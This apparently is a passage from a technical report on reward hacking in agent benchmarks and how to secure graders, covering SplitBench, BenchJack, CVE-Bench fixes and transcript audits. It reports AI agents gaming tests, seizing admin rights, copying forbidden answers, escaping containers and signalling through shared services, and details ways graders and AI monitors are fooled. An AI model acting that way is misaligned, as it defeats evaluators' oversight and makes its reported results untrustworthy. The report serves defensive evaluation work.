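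A simple model shows when this effect is strongest. Say that an agent facing a task either cheats, with probability *x*, or works honestly. Cheating passes with probability *q* and honest work with probability *p*, and each pass earns one point. The agent's average reward is

*xq* + (1 − *x*)*p*,

and a small step of training that tries to increase this average changes the agent's tendency to cheat in proportion to

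*x*(1 − *x*)(*q* − *p*).

If honest work succeeds 80% of the time and the loophole only 50%, the result is negative and training discourages cheating. On an impossible task, *p* is zero, so training encourages cheating if the loophole ever works. If cheating always fails too, both probabilities are zero and training neither encourages nor penalises it. The first part of the expression is tiny when the agent almost never cheats, so the habit grows slowly at first and can then speed up.

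Real training is more complicated, partly because a habit learned on one task can carry over to others. Still, the model explains why impossible tasks and weak graders do much more harm together than either does alone.

OpenAI found both in its own training. In May, for example, it asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that the agent could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. It says that unstable infrastructure and small set-up mistakes make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended at the scale of its training.

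In other cases, agents got around an obstacle and earned a positive reward. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it exactly. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, using a website that had no way to set the time. It took administrator rights on its machine and changed the time. The grader presumably found that the result matched the instructions.

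OpenAI says this out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. It believes the faulty rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. The timing is consistent with this, but OpenAI has not reported a comparison run without those rewards, so other changes during training could explain some of the increase. OpenAI also notes that users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut. A training grader therefore has to distinguish clever solutions from forbidden ones, which is harder than checking the result.

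OpenAI's examples don't show how common such faults are. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated this for ordinary programming tasks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong fixes and ran them against each project's own tests. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, at least one wrong fix passed the tests in 14 of 49 tasks. The same happened in 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result in R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks.

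The samples are small, and all 14 faulty SWE-bench tasks came from two of the 12 software projects, so the true rate could be well above or below a quarter. The R2E-Gym search was also limited to one wrong fix per task, and a longer search would probably have found more faulty tasks.

Rajan then checked whether models score higher on the tasks with weak tests. Across 134 published sets of results on SWE-bench Verified, the average pass rate was 14 percentage points higher on these tasks than on the others, after allowing for difficulty as rated by human programmers. The reported 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 16 points but is probably too narrow, because all 134 sets of results cover the same 49 tasks, and adding more models does little to show how large the gap would be on other tasks.

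Some of the 14-point gap may come from correct fixes rather than false credit. Lax tests accept more wrong fixes, but they also accept correct ones that an overly strict test would reject. Rewarding those correct fixes in training would do no harm.

A model that earns a reward for an incorrect fix may have made an honest mistake that the tests failed to catch. The reward then encourages careless work rather than attacks on the grader. The harm could still spread beyond programming. Rajan cites a November 2025 report in which Anthropic linked rewards for wrong behaviour in coding tasks to broader misconduct, including sabotage.

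## Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

Closer monitoring might have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner in July. Designers can also build a test so that the agent can't reach the grader, or can reach it only through a limited interface.

Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment has to be more secure than the target. The sandbox and the grader are software too, so an agent can use the skills being tested to attack them, and this may take less effort than the task. For example, an agent looking for a flaw in a well-vetted cryptographic library may find it easier to escape from its container on an average Linux system.

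Whether attacking the sandbox takes more effort than doing the task depends on the target. An agent with an easy task would waste its time attacking the sandbox. But ExploitGym's targets include Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, which are hard to attack, and when a task is impossible, any weakness in the grader is easier to exploit than the bug. The environment therefore has to withstand an agent stuck on the suite's hardest task.

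One objection is that many agents never try to cheat. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which records in a telecom company's data belonged to the same customer. One agent worked out the answers from the records and another downloaded them from the internet, and both got full marks. So a flaw in a test doesn't make every score on it false.

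This is a good reason not to discard old scores as soon as someone finds a hole in a suite. Evaluators should still close the hole, because they can't know in advance which models will exploit it. Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish "inner protections", which rely on the agent's own restraint, from "outer protections" built into the environment. They criticize current benchmarks for relying almost entirely on inner protections, such as prompts that forbid cheating.

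### The trust boundary

The trust boundary is the line between what the agent can change and what the grader relies on. In the Thumbnailer task, the agent can change anything in its own container and send Thumbnailer any photo. The grader relies on its copy of the flag, the program that compares the agent's answer with that copy, and the record of the run. The boundary fails if the agent can alter any of these. The grader's copy of the flag must also stay secret, because an agent that can read it can submit the flag without attacking Thumbnailer.

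In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Hao Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such holes in ten popular agent benchmarks. Their auditing tool, BenchJack, guides a coding agent through three stages. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches the code for eight known classes of flaw, and then builds a cheat that earns the highest score it can without solving any tasks. The cheat must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

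BenchJack reported 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the cheat worked on only one group of tasks because the tasks are so varied. The benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, desktop software and similar work, and none is an exploit suite.

| Defect | Benchmarks in which it was a main weakness |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share a machine | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
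| The grader trusts output that the agent controls | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The answers are within the agent's reach | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The grader runs text from the agent as code | NetArena, AgentBench |

When the agent and the grader share a machine, the agent can alter the tests or the tools they depend on before grading starts. Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, ran its tests in the container where the agent had just worked.

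A grader can also go wrong by trusting a report that the agent's code could have written. SWE-bench Verified applies the agent's fix to a program, runs the tests and reads the results from the same container. The agent's code also runs in that container, so it can change the reported results.

An agent can sometimes find the answers in a file, in a project's history or on a public website. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's history.

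The near-perfect scores show what an auditor can achieve when it sets out to cheat and can study the benchmark's code. They don't measure how often agents cheat. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three models to cheat but didn't show them the grader's code. The models succeeded on 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

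Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the flaws. The patches stopped almost all of the original cheats, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four benchmarks ended up with less than half their original share of vulnerable tasks. After up to three rounds of patching, under 10% of the tasks in those four were still vulnerable, and two of them had no vulnerable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable after one round. The researchers attribute this to designs that let the agent and the grader share an environment, which patching the code can't fix. That explanation doesn't fit every benchmark, because their audit lists a shared environment among the main weaknesses of SWE-bench Pro, which was one of the four.

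### A separate machine for grading

The most obvious fix is to grade the work on a machine the agent has never used. Zheng and colleagues estimated how much this would help by examining 419 episodes of cheating in 178 versions of tasks from three benchmarks. They worked out which episodes each of six common practices would have made impossible by itself.

Grading on a separate machine closed each of four kinds of weakness in 82–95% of the tasks exposed to it: hidden material that the agent can see, grading files that it can control, unapproved material that reaches the grader, and scores read from an untrustworthy place. Hiding the grader's files until grading starts is much easier and achieved most of the same effect on visible hidden material. Running the agent without administrator rights closed about half of the cases involving visible material or controllable files.

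Blocking the network would have prevented only 2% of the cheating in this collection, but this figure shouldn't guide the design of cyber tests, because most of the cheating here took place on the agent's own machine, whereas nearly all of the baseline cheating that Dreadnode found on Cybench involved the web. The percentages are also judgements about past episodes, and an agent that found one route closed might have looked for another.

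None of the six practices helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass or with success conditions that are too easy to meet, because moving a test to another machine doesn't change what it accepts as a pass.

Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of separating the grader from the agent. They told Claude Opus 5 to cheat on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, first with the original graders and then with the grader on a separate machine. They also tested a version that a weaker model had attacked and repaired for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

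| | Honest attempts | Cheating, no help | Cheating, with published exploits | Cheating, with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separate machine | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Separate machine after repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separating the grader from the agent more than halved the success of an agent that couldn't see the grader's code, and it didn't hinder honest agents. It hardly affected an agent that could read the code, because such an agent can craft a submission that the grader will wrongly accept, without touching the grader itself. This case matters because many suites publish their graders, and the July agents had read the ExploitGym paper.

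An agent can still tamper with grading through its submission, which has to cross the boundary to the grader. In one task, agents had to fix a bug in an astronomy library. The first version with a separate grading machine copied over the agent's whole working folder, including any tests the agent had replaced. The repaired version copied only the file that the bug fix should change and used the grader's own tests. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders without letting the list of copied files change, the best-informed attacker succeeded in 86.6% of attempts, compared with 63.1% when the list could change.

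### Replaying the work in a clean copy

*Who Grades the Agent?* describes SplitBench, a grading framework from November 2026 that further restricts what passes from the agent's environment to the grader. When the agent finishes, SplitBench shuts down its environment and looks only in the folders where the task's output should be. It lists the files that changed, checks them against size limits, and copies them into a fresh version of the original environment. It leaves out everything else, including any programs the agent left running.

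Transferring only the permitted folders to the grading machine defeats a known attack on Terminal-Bench, in which the agent replaces a download tool that the tests later use. The tool is outside those folders, so the replacement never reaches the grading machine.

SplitBench also starts a new environment for each test, or for each group of tests that the original suite ran together. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent writes a single program that has to work in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python version first, so it could tamper with the C version. Running the two versions in separate environments prevents this.

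A copy of the agent's files loses anything that isn't a file. If the task is to set up a working server, the copy may not contain a running one. SplitBench also drops software installed outside the permitted folders, even if the agent had a good reason to install it.

### A verdict that the agent's code can't write

A clean machine still has to run the agent's code to test it, and the code could take over the machine and report that it passed. SplitBench assumes this will happen and makes such a report worthless.

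SplitBench keeps the grader out of the agent's reach by separating the program that runs the code from the program that judges the result. For example, the agent might have to add a feature to a small programming language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" gives "ace". An ordinary test asks for the result, compares it with "ace" and reports a pass if they match, all on the same machine. In SplitBench, the machine that runs the agent's code receives only the question and sends back an answer. A trusted program on another machine, which the paper calls the Oracle, compares that answer with "ace". The agent's code can send back any answer, but only the correct one passes.

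The answer must also fit a strict format and size limit, because an agent could attack the Oracle with a malformed one. In testing, a reviewer found that one task's Oracle allocated as much memory as the agent's answer specified, enough to crash the machine. The designers then limited the memory of every Oracle. ExploitBench's private pipe has a similar purpose but is less well protected from the agent's code.

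The Oracle can't detect how the agent's code produced the answer. If the code gets it from another program that already has the feature, the answer is still correct.

### Secrets, services and logs

Agents can know almost everything about how SplitBench grades them. Only the hidden test data and a random seed, which the operator chooses for each run, have to stay secret. The seed determines any random test inputs, so an agent that has read the grading code still can't predict them.

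In a flag task, the equivalent is a new random flag for every run. A flag copied from a public walkthrough or another agent's run would then be useless. Random flags would also have prevented the July shortcut, which let agents derive the flag for any task, as long as the new flags didn't depend on anything the agents could see. Changing the flag takes almost no effort, but it doesn't stop an agent from copying an attack's method.

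Runs should also share no services. In July, agents passed messages through a package service that many runs shared. SplitBench gives each agent its own private network with at most two exits, one for requests to the company that hosts the model and one to websites on the task's approved list. The agent never holds the account's password or key. By default, it also can't use the model company's file storage, where one run could leave material for the next.

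These exits would not have solved the July problem by themselves, because the agents had permission to use the package service. SplitBench can control which sites an agent visits but not what it does there. Evaluators could give each run its own copy of the packages and delete it afterwards, but they would need storage for the copies and would have to keep them up to date.

The evaluator needs a record that the agent can't edit. SplitBench records every request to the model outside the sandbox and treats the agent's own transcript as untrusted. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest monitoring file access and tool use from outside as well.

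Zheng and colleagues tested how much outside records help. They used their system to classify 144 runs as honest on a safe task, honest on a vulnerable task, or cheating. It reached a verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121 of them, or 96%. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as errors lowers the figure to 84%. The system never classified a cheating run as fully clean, but it misclassified three honest runs as cheating.

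A language model that saw only the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. Comparing against this model probably exaggerates the value of outside records, because it was a weak baseline. If it faced the same mix of runs, it could have scored 58% by calling every run honest. The basic check of the outside records needs no language model and takes under two minutes, while the full analysis costs $5–10 per run.

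### Converting two coding suites

SplitBench was tested on all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, a suite of long programming tasks in real projects. The goal was to change only how each task was graded and keep its instructions and tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the grading for each task, and a second agent running the same model looked for mistakes.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
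|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 89 | 113 |
| Converted | 68 | 112 |
| Unsuitable for SplitBench's design | 14 | 0 |
| Left out for other reasons | 7 | 1 |

A typical conversion took just under two hours and cost about $10 in computing at public prices. The reviewer sent back 173 of the 180 conversions at least once and found a security problem in 67, so the review was essential.

In 87 of the DeepSWE tasks, the new grading is only partly separate. These tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that the agent hasn't broken existing features. Converting them all would have taken a lot of work, so SplitBench still relies on the original test program's report on them. An agent could forge that report, but it would have to give correct answers to the tests of the new feature.

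To check whether honest scores stayed the same, the designers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attempt every task twice with each grader, then regraded each attempt with the other grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had wrongly counted crashed tests as passes. In another 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last involved a program that behaved differently from run to run.

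The designers left five tasks out of the 98.7% figure because the tasks' original tests check things that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server. The figure also omits seven of GPT-6.1 Sol's attempts, which SplitBench wrongly rejected without grading because of an error in two conversions. Counting those seven as disagreements would lower the agreement to 98.2%.

The pass counts changed little:

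| | Original grading, two runs | SplitBench, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 121 and 120 | 118 and 125 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 142 and 142 | 140 and 134 |

Sonnet did about as well with either grader. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged five fewer passes under SplitBench, which may be due to chance or to the stricter environment, where agents can't use their provider's web search. Agents took about the same time under both.

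### How far false passes fell

While converting the tasks, Opus 5.5 also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how easily a submission could fool them. SplitBench accepted none, but this result is less informative because the designers admitted a conversion only after it rejected every attack written for it. Terminal-Bench has since released four newer versions, and the latest has a hardened grader.

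In a fairer test after the conversions were complete, Opus 5.5 attacked each of the 180 tasks twice, once with only a description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. It never had the hidden answers. The model's safety filters stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

| | Description only | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| False passes | 22 (16%) | 42 (25%) |
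| Because the original tests were too weak | 14 | 33 |
| Because the answers were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Because the code faked the feature | 0 | 3 |
| Because of a mistake in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, the designers had the model attack the original graders. It got a false pass in 71 of 96 completed attempts, or 74%. When SplitBench graded the same 71 submissions, it rejected 55. Together, these results suggest that SplitBench removed about two-thirds of the false passes, or somewhat more. The estimate is rough because safety filters interfered with 264 of the 360 attacks on the original graders, and the 96 completed attempts may not be typical.

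Most of the remaining false passes came from weak tests in the original suites. For example, one task asks the agent to count the tokens, or pieces of text, in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. Securing the grader doesn't prevent a test like this from giving false credit. The designers found similar weaknesses in 34 of the 180 tasks.

In October 2026, Harbor, the framework that both suites use, added a less demanding option, a tool that runs submitted code with restricted rights inside the grading container. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. The expected answers stay in the same container as the agent's code, so their safety depends on file permissions and the operating system. Each task's author also has to choose to use the tool.

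### From coding tasks to exploits

Some of these repairs would work for exploit suites with little change. Suppose an agent submits a photo that takes over Thumbnailer. The evaluator could start a fresh Thumbnailer with a new flag, send it the photo and check whether the new flag comes back. A flag the agent had obtained some other way would no longer earn a pass, and nothing the agent had done to the first copy would affect the result. The evaluator would have to run this test several times, or an exploit that works only half the time might get no credit.

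Other attacks are harder to replay. An agent breaking into a company network chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so its work may not fit into a file that the evaluator can run again. SplitBench can't currently grade even the Thumbnailer task, because it doesn't support running services, special privileges or network access during grading. Eight of the 14 Terminal-Bench tasks that don't suit its design need special privileges or a program left running.

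The trust boundary also moves during an exploit task. SplitBench keeps the expected answers away from any machine that runs the agent's code, but a flag has to be on the target because the agent proves success by reading it. At the start, Thumbnailer's machine is on the grader's side of the boundary. Once the attack succeeds, the agent may control everything on it, including any logs or grading programs the designer left there. The safest design keeps everything the grader needs, except the flag, off the target.

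Exploit suites also need to treat crashes differently from ordinary programming benchmarks. SplitBench fails a submission if its code crashes or hangs the test environment, which is reasonable for ordinary programming. But a successful exploit may crash or hang its target, so an exploit suite that copied this rule would deny credit to some successful exploits, as in the CVE-Bench cases that Bulanek reported.

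The biggest difference is how far the evaluator can trust the sandbox. SplitBench assumes its containers hold, and its designers told Opus 5.5 not to try to escape them or attack the network exits. They added this instruction because the model's safety filters otherwise stopped the attacks. Agents in an exploit evaluation may have no such filters, and in July they used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. *Who Grades the Agent?* acknowledges that an attack like this would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up.

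Its designers recommend keeping the isolation software patched or replacing containers with something stronger, such as lightweight virtual machines. This matters most for kernel tasks, because a container shares its host's kernel. An agent that learns to exploit a kernel bug may also have learned to escape its container, unless the host already has the fix.

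## Testing a grader before and during use

Separating the grader from the agent prevents tampering, but the grader may still accept the wrong evidence. Evaluators can find this fault by testing the grader on runs whose correct verdict they already know.

### Runs with a known verdict

For the Thumbnailer task, a set of test runs might look like this:

| Test run | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
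|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The grader passes runs by default |
| The reference solution, a working exploit from the designers | Pass | The task is broken, or the grader can't recognise the expected attack |
| The reference solution with one necessary step spoiled | Fail | The grader doesn't check that step |
| A correct variant, such as a different exploit for the same bug | Pass | The success condition is too narrow |
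| An attempt by a reviewer paid to get false credit | Fail | The task has a loophole or a leaked answer |

An agent that does nothing is easy to run and can expose a serious fault in a grader. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran one on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grader checks only that the bookings haven't changed, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. An exploit suite that gives credit for a correct "not exploitable" answer could have the same fault if its grader counted an empty reply as that answer.

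A reference solution shows that a task can be solved and that the grader accepts at least one solution. Most ExploitGym tasks came without one, but the *CVE-Bench* paper describes a reference exploit for each of that suite's 40 vulnerabilities. Evaluators should rerun reference solutions before every evaluation, because tasks break over time. In OSWorld, a suite of desktop tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning reference solutions would have revealed the broken tasks, because solutions that used to pass would have failed.

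A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a suite in which coding agents revive old software. Its builders found 28 faults in their own graders, of which 24 denied credit to correct work and two gave false credit. They had first blamed the model for all but one of these faults. Running the reference program through the grader had shown only that the two agreed on the cases tested. The builders therefore added a check in which they solved every case exactly as the agent was instructed to and recorded the size of the remaining error. If work that follows the instructions fails, the fault is in the instructions or the grader.

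The spoiled solution comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a suite in which agents do office jobs by sending requests to simulated web services. Before any model attempts a task, a program confirms that the grader fails a blank run and passes the answer key. The program then corrupts the evidence for each of the grader's checks and confirms that the run fails. Wan and colleagues added this third test because many useless graders pass the first two. For example, a grader that accepted any submitted answer would fail the blank run and pass the answer key.

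The paid reviewer should have to produce a false pass, since a plausible description of a loophole may be wrong. *Veritas* (2026), which audits the official graders of six benchmarks, confirms a fault only after someone has run a counterexample against the real grader. One AI agent looks for weak points in the grader's code, and a second tries to refute each finding before the test. The audit found that the grader for one biology task did not penalize naming the wrong genes. It also tested the auditor on one grader written to be correct and another with a planted defect, a control needed to tell a good auditor from one that reports faults everywhere.

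One round of attacks is not enough, because repairs can leave some holes open or create new ones. BenchJack found this when it attacked the benchmarks that its designers had patched.

### The CVE-Bench correction

The first version of CVE-Bench had a fault that let agents pass by contacting a forbidden server themselves. The simpler checks would have missed it, because an idle agent would have failed and the reference exploit would have passed, as they should. The designers found the fault by investigating GPT-4o's surprising passes in pilot runs, and then closed the server to everything except the web application.

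*CVE-Bench v2.0* describes a second, larger correction. Some tasks call for a time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker who can't see a database's contents extracts them by making the database pause whenever a guess is right. The grader used to check the database's log for the pause command. But a database can skip part of a query, so the command could appear in the log without running. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column.

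| Correction | Tasks affected | Reported fall in agents' success rates |
|---|---|---|
| The server accepts traffic only from the application | 3 | Up to 10% |
| The agent must extract data from the database | 9 | Up to 32.5% |

The designers also fixed two tasks that counted a failed login as a success and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password.

The size of the falls is hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues describe the larger one as absolute, but nine tasks are only 22.5% of a 40-task suite, and three tasks are 7.5%. If the rates cover the whole suite, neither correction alone could have lowered a score by the reported amount. Perhaps the rates cover only part of the suite, or the agents did worse by chance when the designers ran them again. Grading the same stored runs with both the old and new graders, where the records allow it, would have removed this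 doubt. Both old success conditions were certainly faulty, because agents could meet them without carrying out the attack.

Zhu and colleagues used the repair to demonstrate their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 items: ten on whether only an agent with the right skill can complete the task, 20 on whether the grader recognises success correctly, and 13 on reporting. These are the most useful ones for an exploit suite:

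| Item | What the designers should do |
|---|---|
| T.3 | Detect the loss of an outside service and end the evaluation |
| T.9 | Provide an automatic solver that completes the task |
| T.10 | Investigate odd results in pilot runs |
| O.c.1 | Give evidence of an AI judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people |
| O.g.1 | Accept every end state that a successful agent could produce |
| O.g.2 | Check for changes outside the target as well |
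| O.g.3 | Require an end state that a trivial change can't produce |

The two accounts of the repair cite different items. The blog post *CVE-Bench v2.0* cites T.10 for the forbidden server and O.g.3 for the SQL injection, while the paper by Zhu and colleagues cites T.9 and O.g.1 respectively. The blog post's choices fit better because the kind of solver T.9 describes would also have passed under the faulty grader, and O.g.1 mainly guards against missed credit, whereas this grader gave false credit.

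Correcting a suite changes the test, so scores from the corrected version aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tests agents that revise their own methods, uses version 2.1.0 of CVE-Bench because of faults in the original.

### Six faults in a finished grader

Wan and colleagues had taken unusual care with APIFlow-Bench before they asked an independent reviewer to attack it. Besides the calibration runs, they had required that a fairly weak model solve each single-step task in at least three of ten attempts. The reviewer tried to build correct solutions that the grader would reject and wrong ones that it would accept. Six of these attacks worked, and the reviewer confirmed each one on the live system.

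| What was wrong | Error |
|---|---|
| The grader expected one success code, and the service correctly returned another | Missed credit |
| The grader demanded a currency unit that the agent had no way to learn | Missed credit |
| The agent could copy the required value from data it already had | False credit |
| A summary page showed a total that the agent was supposed to work out by reading every page | False credit |
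| The agent could skip the whole task by guessing one address | False credit |
| The agent could read a value before the step that was supposed to produce it | False credit |

In all four cases of false credit, the agent reached the correct answer in the wrong way. The spoiled solutions could not have revealed this, because they test whether the grader rejects bad evidence, and here the evidence was real. An exploit suite has the same weakness if an agent can read the correct flag without carrying out an attack.

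Wan and colleagues checked each repair by confirming that the attack now failed and that a correct solution still passed. The second check matters because tightening the rules to close a loophole can easily make a grader reject correct solutions.

The grader had at least six faults. A single reviewer went through it once and kept no record of how many attacks they tried, so finding no faults in three of the suite's seven skill areas is weak evidence that those areas are sound. The faults' effect on scores is also unknown, because all the published scores were measured after the repairs. Still, one person found six faults in a grader that had already passed several automated checks, at least one of them stricter than most suites use.

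### How many passes to read

Once real agents are running, evaluators also need to read transcripts, and a small sample tells them less than one might expect. Suppose a share *r* of a model's passes involved cheating, and a reviewer who reads a cheated pass recognises it with probability *d*. The chance of finding no cheats in *n* passes is

(1 − *dr*)ⁿ.

An audit that finds no cheats rules out, at 95% confidence, any cheating rate that would give less than a 5% chance of finding none. If a perfect reviewer reads 30 passes and finds no cheats, the rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The table gives the highest rate that such an audit cannot rule out.

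| Passes read | Reviewer catches every cheat | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

This matters when two models have close scores. Suppose one model passes 40% of its tasks and another passes 36%, and an audit of 30 of the first model's passes finds nothing wrong. If 9.5% of the first model's passes were still false, its real score would be about 36%, which would erase its lead.

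Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used the same calculation to work out how many transcripts an evaluator should plan to review. To rule out a violation rate above 5%, an evaluator needs about 60 clean transcripts if the reviewer catches every violation, 75 if the reviewer catches 80%, and 120 if the reviewer catches half. They assume that a person checks every suspected violation, so false alarms don't count.

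Estimating the rate of cheating takes more transcripts. If the audit finds three cheats in 30 passes, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of error of less than five percentage points if the true rate is below 10%.

These calculations assume that the transcripts are independent, but they often aren't. Thirty passes on the same three tasks reveal little about loopholes in the rest of the suite, so an auditor should spread the sample over as many tasks as possible. Wan and colleagues faced a similar problem with tasks that all 19 of their models had failed. If the 19 models were independent, the chance of a given model passing such a task could still be as high as 14.6%. But the models came from only about seven separate training pipelines, and using seven as the sample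 size raises that limit to 34.8%.

On a hard suite, reading every pass is often simpler than sampling, because a model may pass only 30 tasks out of several hundred. It also eliminates sampling error for those runs, though the reviewer can still make mistakes. ExploitGym's agent judges examined every captured flag.

### Reading the fails too

An audit that covers only passes can only lower a score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) instead samples only runs that a benchmark had recorded as failures. Two AI judges and two groups of people sorted these runs into real failures by the agent, correct work that the grader had rejected, broken tasks, and cases with too little evidence. Neither group saw the other's labels or the AI judges' labels. This design can estimate how often a grader wrongly fails a run but not how often it wrongly passes one, so an evaluator who wants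 both estimates needs to sample both passes and failures.

Runs graded as failures can also include some that never tested the skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts. According to Mohl and colleagues, one model in that review refused roughly 30% of its tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. An automatic grader marks such refusals as wrong answers.

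### What AI reviewers miss

At this scale, AI models have to do much of the reading. Mohl and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find flaws in the transcripts of several benchmarks, including CVE-Bench, judged against human labels. The models had mixed results in spotting agents with improper access to the answer.

| Reviewer | Violations caught | Clean runs wrongly flagged |
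|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
| Flag if either model does | 75% | 20% |

Because violations were rare, 63% of the flags from the combined reviewer were false alarms. On CVE-Bench the models flagged almost every run, probably because its tasks require agents to seek out information they aren't supposed to have. A person who knows the suite has to check each flagged run before anyone calls it cheating.

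ExploitGym used several judges and sent split verdicts to a person. This catches some of these errors but can miss others. In the development data from Mohl and colleagues, people had found 32 violations in 298 transcripts. Both models caught 12 of these, only one model caught another eight, and neither caught the remaining 12. Reviewing the split verdicts would have recovered the eight but not the 12 that both models missed.

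To estimate such shared misses, people also need to read some runs that the judges agreed were clean. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results to represent all the runs. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate well takes about 100 confirmed violations. If one run in ten contains a violation, people would need to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many.

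Planting violations is quicker, but it doesn't always work. When Mohl and colleagues put the answers within agents' reach, the agents often ignored them and did the task honestly, sometimes failing it. An evaluator who tests a reviewer this way has to confirm that the agent used the planted answer.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. In one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 got into an application using its built-in secret key, which the model apparently remembered from training. The human grader and both AI reviewers were unsure whether this was a violation. A real attacker could look up the same key, so whether it counts as a violation depends on whether the designers meant to test discovery or attack. They need to decide that before the audit starts.

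### Alerts and stopping rules

Designers should act on some faults before the full audit. Zhu and colleagues advise them to compare results across tasks, because easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and agents that succeed only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut. An exploit suite can add alerts, for instance when an agent submits a flag without having sent anything to the target, or when a run passes a task that the designers know is impossible. These alerts should apply equally to every model, not only to weak ones whose passes look surprising.

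Implausible failures should also trigger an alert. In APIFlow-Bench, all 19 models failed 18 of the 226 multi-step tasks on every attempt. Wan and colleagues found that the grader checked steps that the shortened instructions didn't mention. The tasks were possible, since a reference solution passed each one, but Wan and colleagues didn't determine whether the instructions or the models caused the failures.

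Evaluators should also decide in advance what will stop a run. If the grader crashes or an outside service fails, the remaining results are not valid measurements, so Bulanek wants a crash to halt the run, and the checklist has an item on lost services. Stopping is more urgent when an agent attacks something out of scope. A written rule might have halted the ExploitGym run that OpenAI's staff let continue in June 2026, but only if somebody had foreseen that kind of activity.

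If an evaluator finds a fault in the grader partway through a comparison, they have to apply the repaired grader to every model's runs, including those already scored. Otherwise the models tested later are graded more strictly.

### What to report

A single percentage conceals most of this work. Here is how a fuller report might look for an invented evaluation of 200 runs:

| | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 200 |
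| Excluded (six grader crashes, four network failures) | 10 |
| Raw passes | 50 of 190 (26.3%) |
| Passes read | 50 |
| Passes rejected after reading | 8 |
| Audited passes | 42 of 190 (22.1%) |
| Fails read | 40 of 140 |
| Fails that should have passed | 2 |

Two errors in the sample of 40 fails suggest about seven in all 140, which would raise the audited score to 25.8%, close to the raw score. But the 95% confidence interval allows for up to about 24 missed successes, which would put the score near 35%. The ten excluded runs add more uncertainty. With them included, the audited score would range from 21.0% of the 200 runs started, if none of the ten would have passed, to 26.0%, if all would have.

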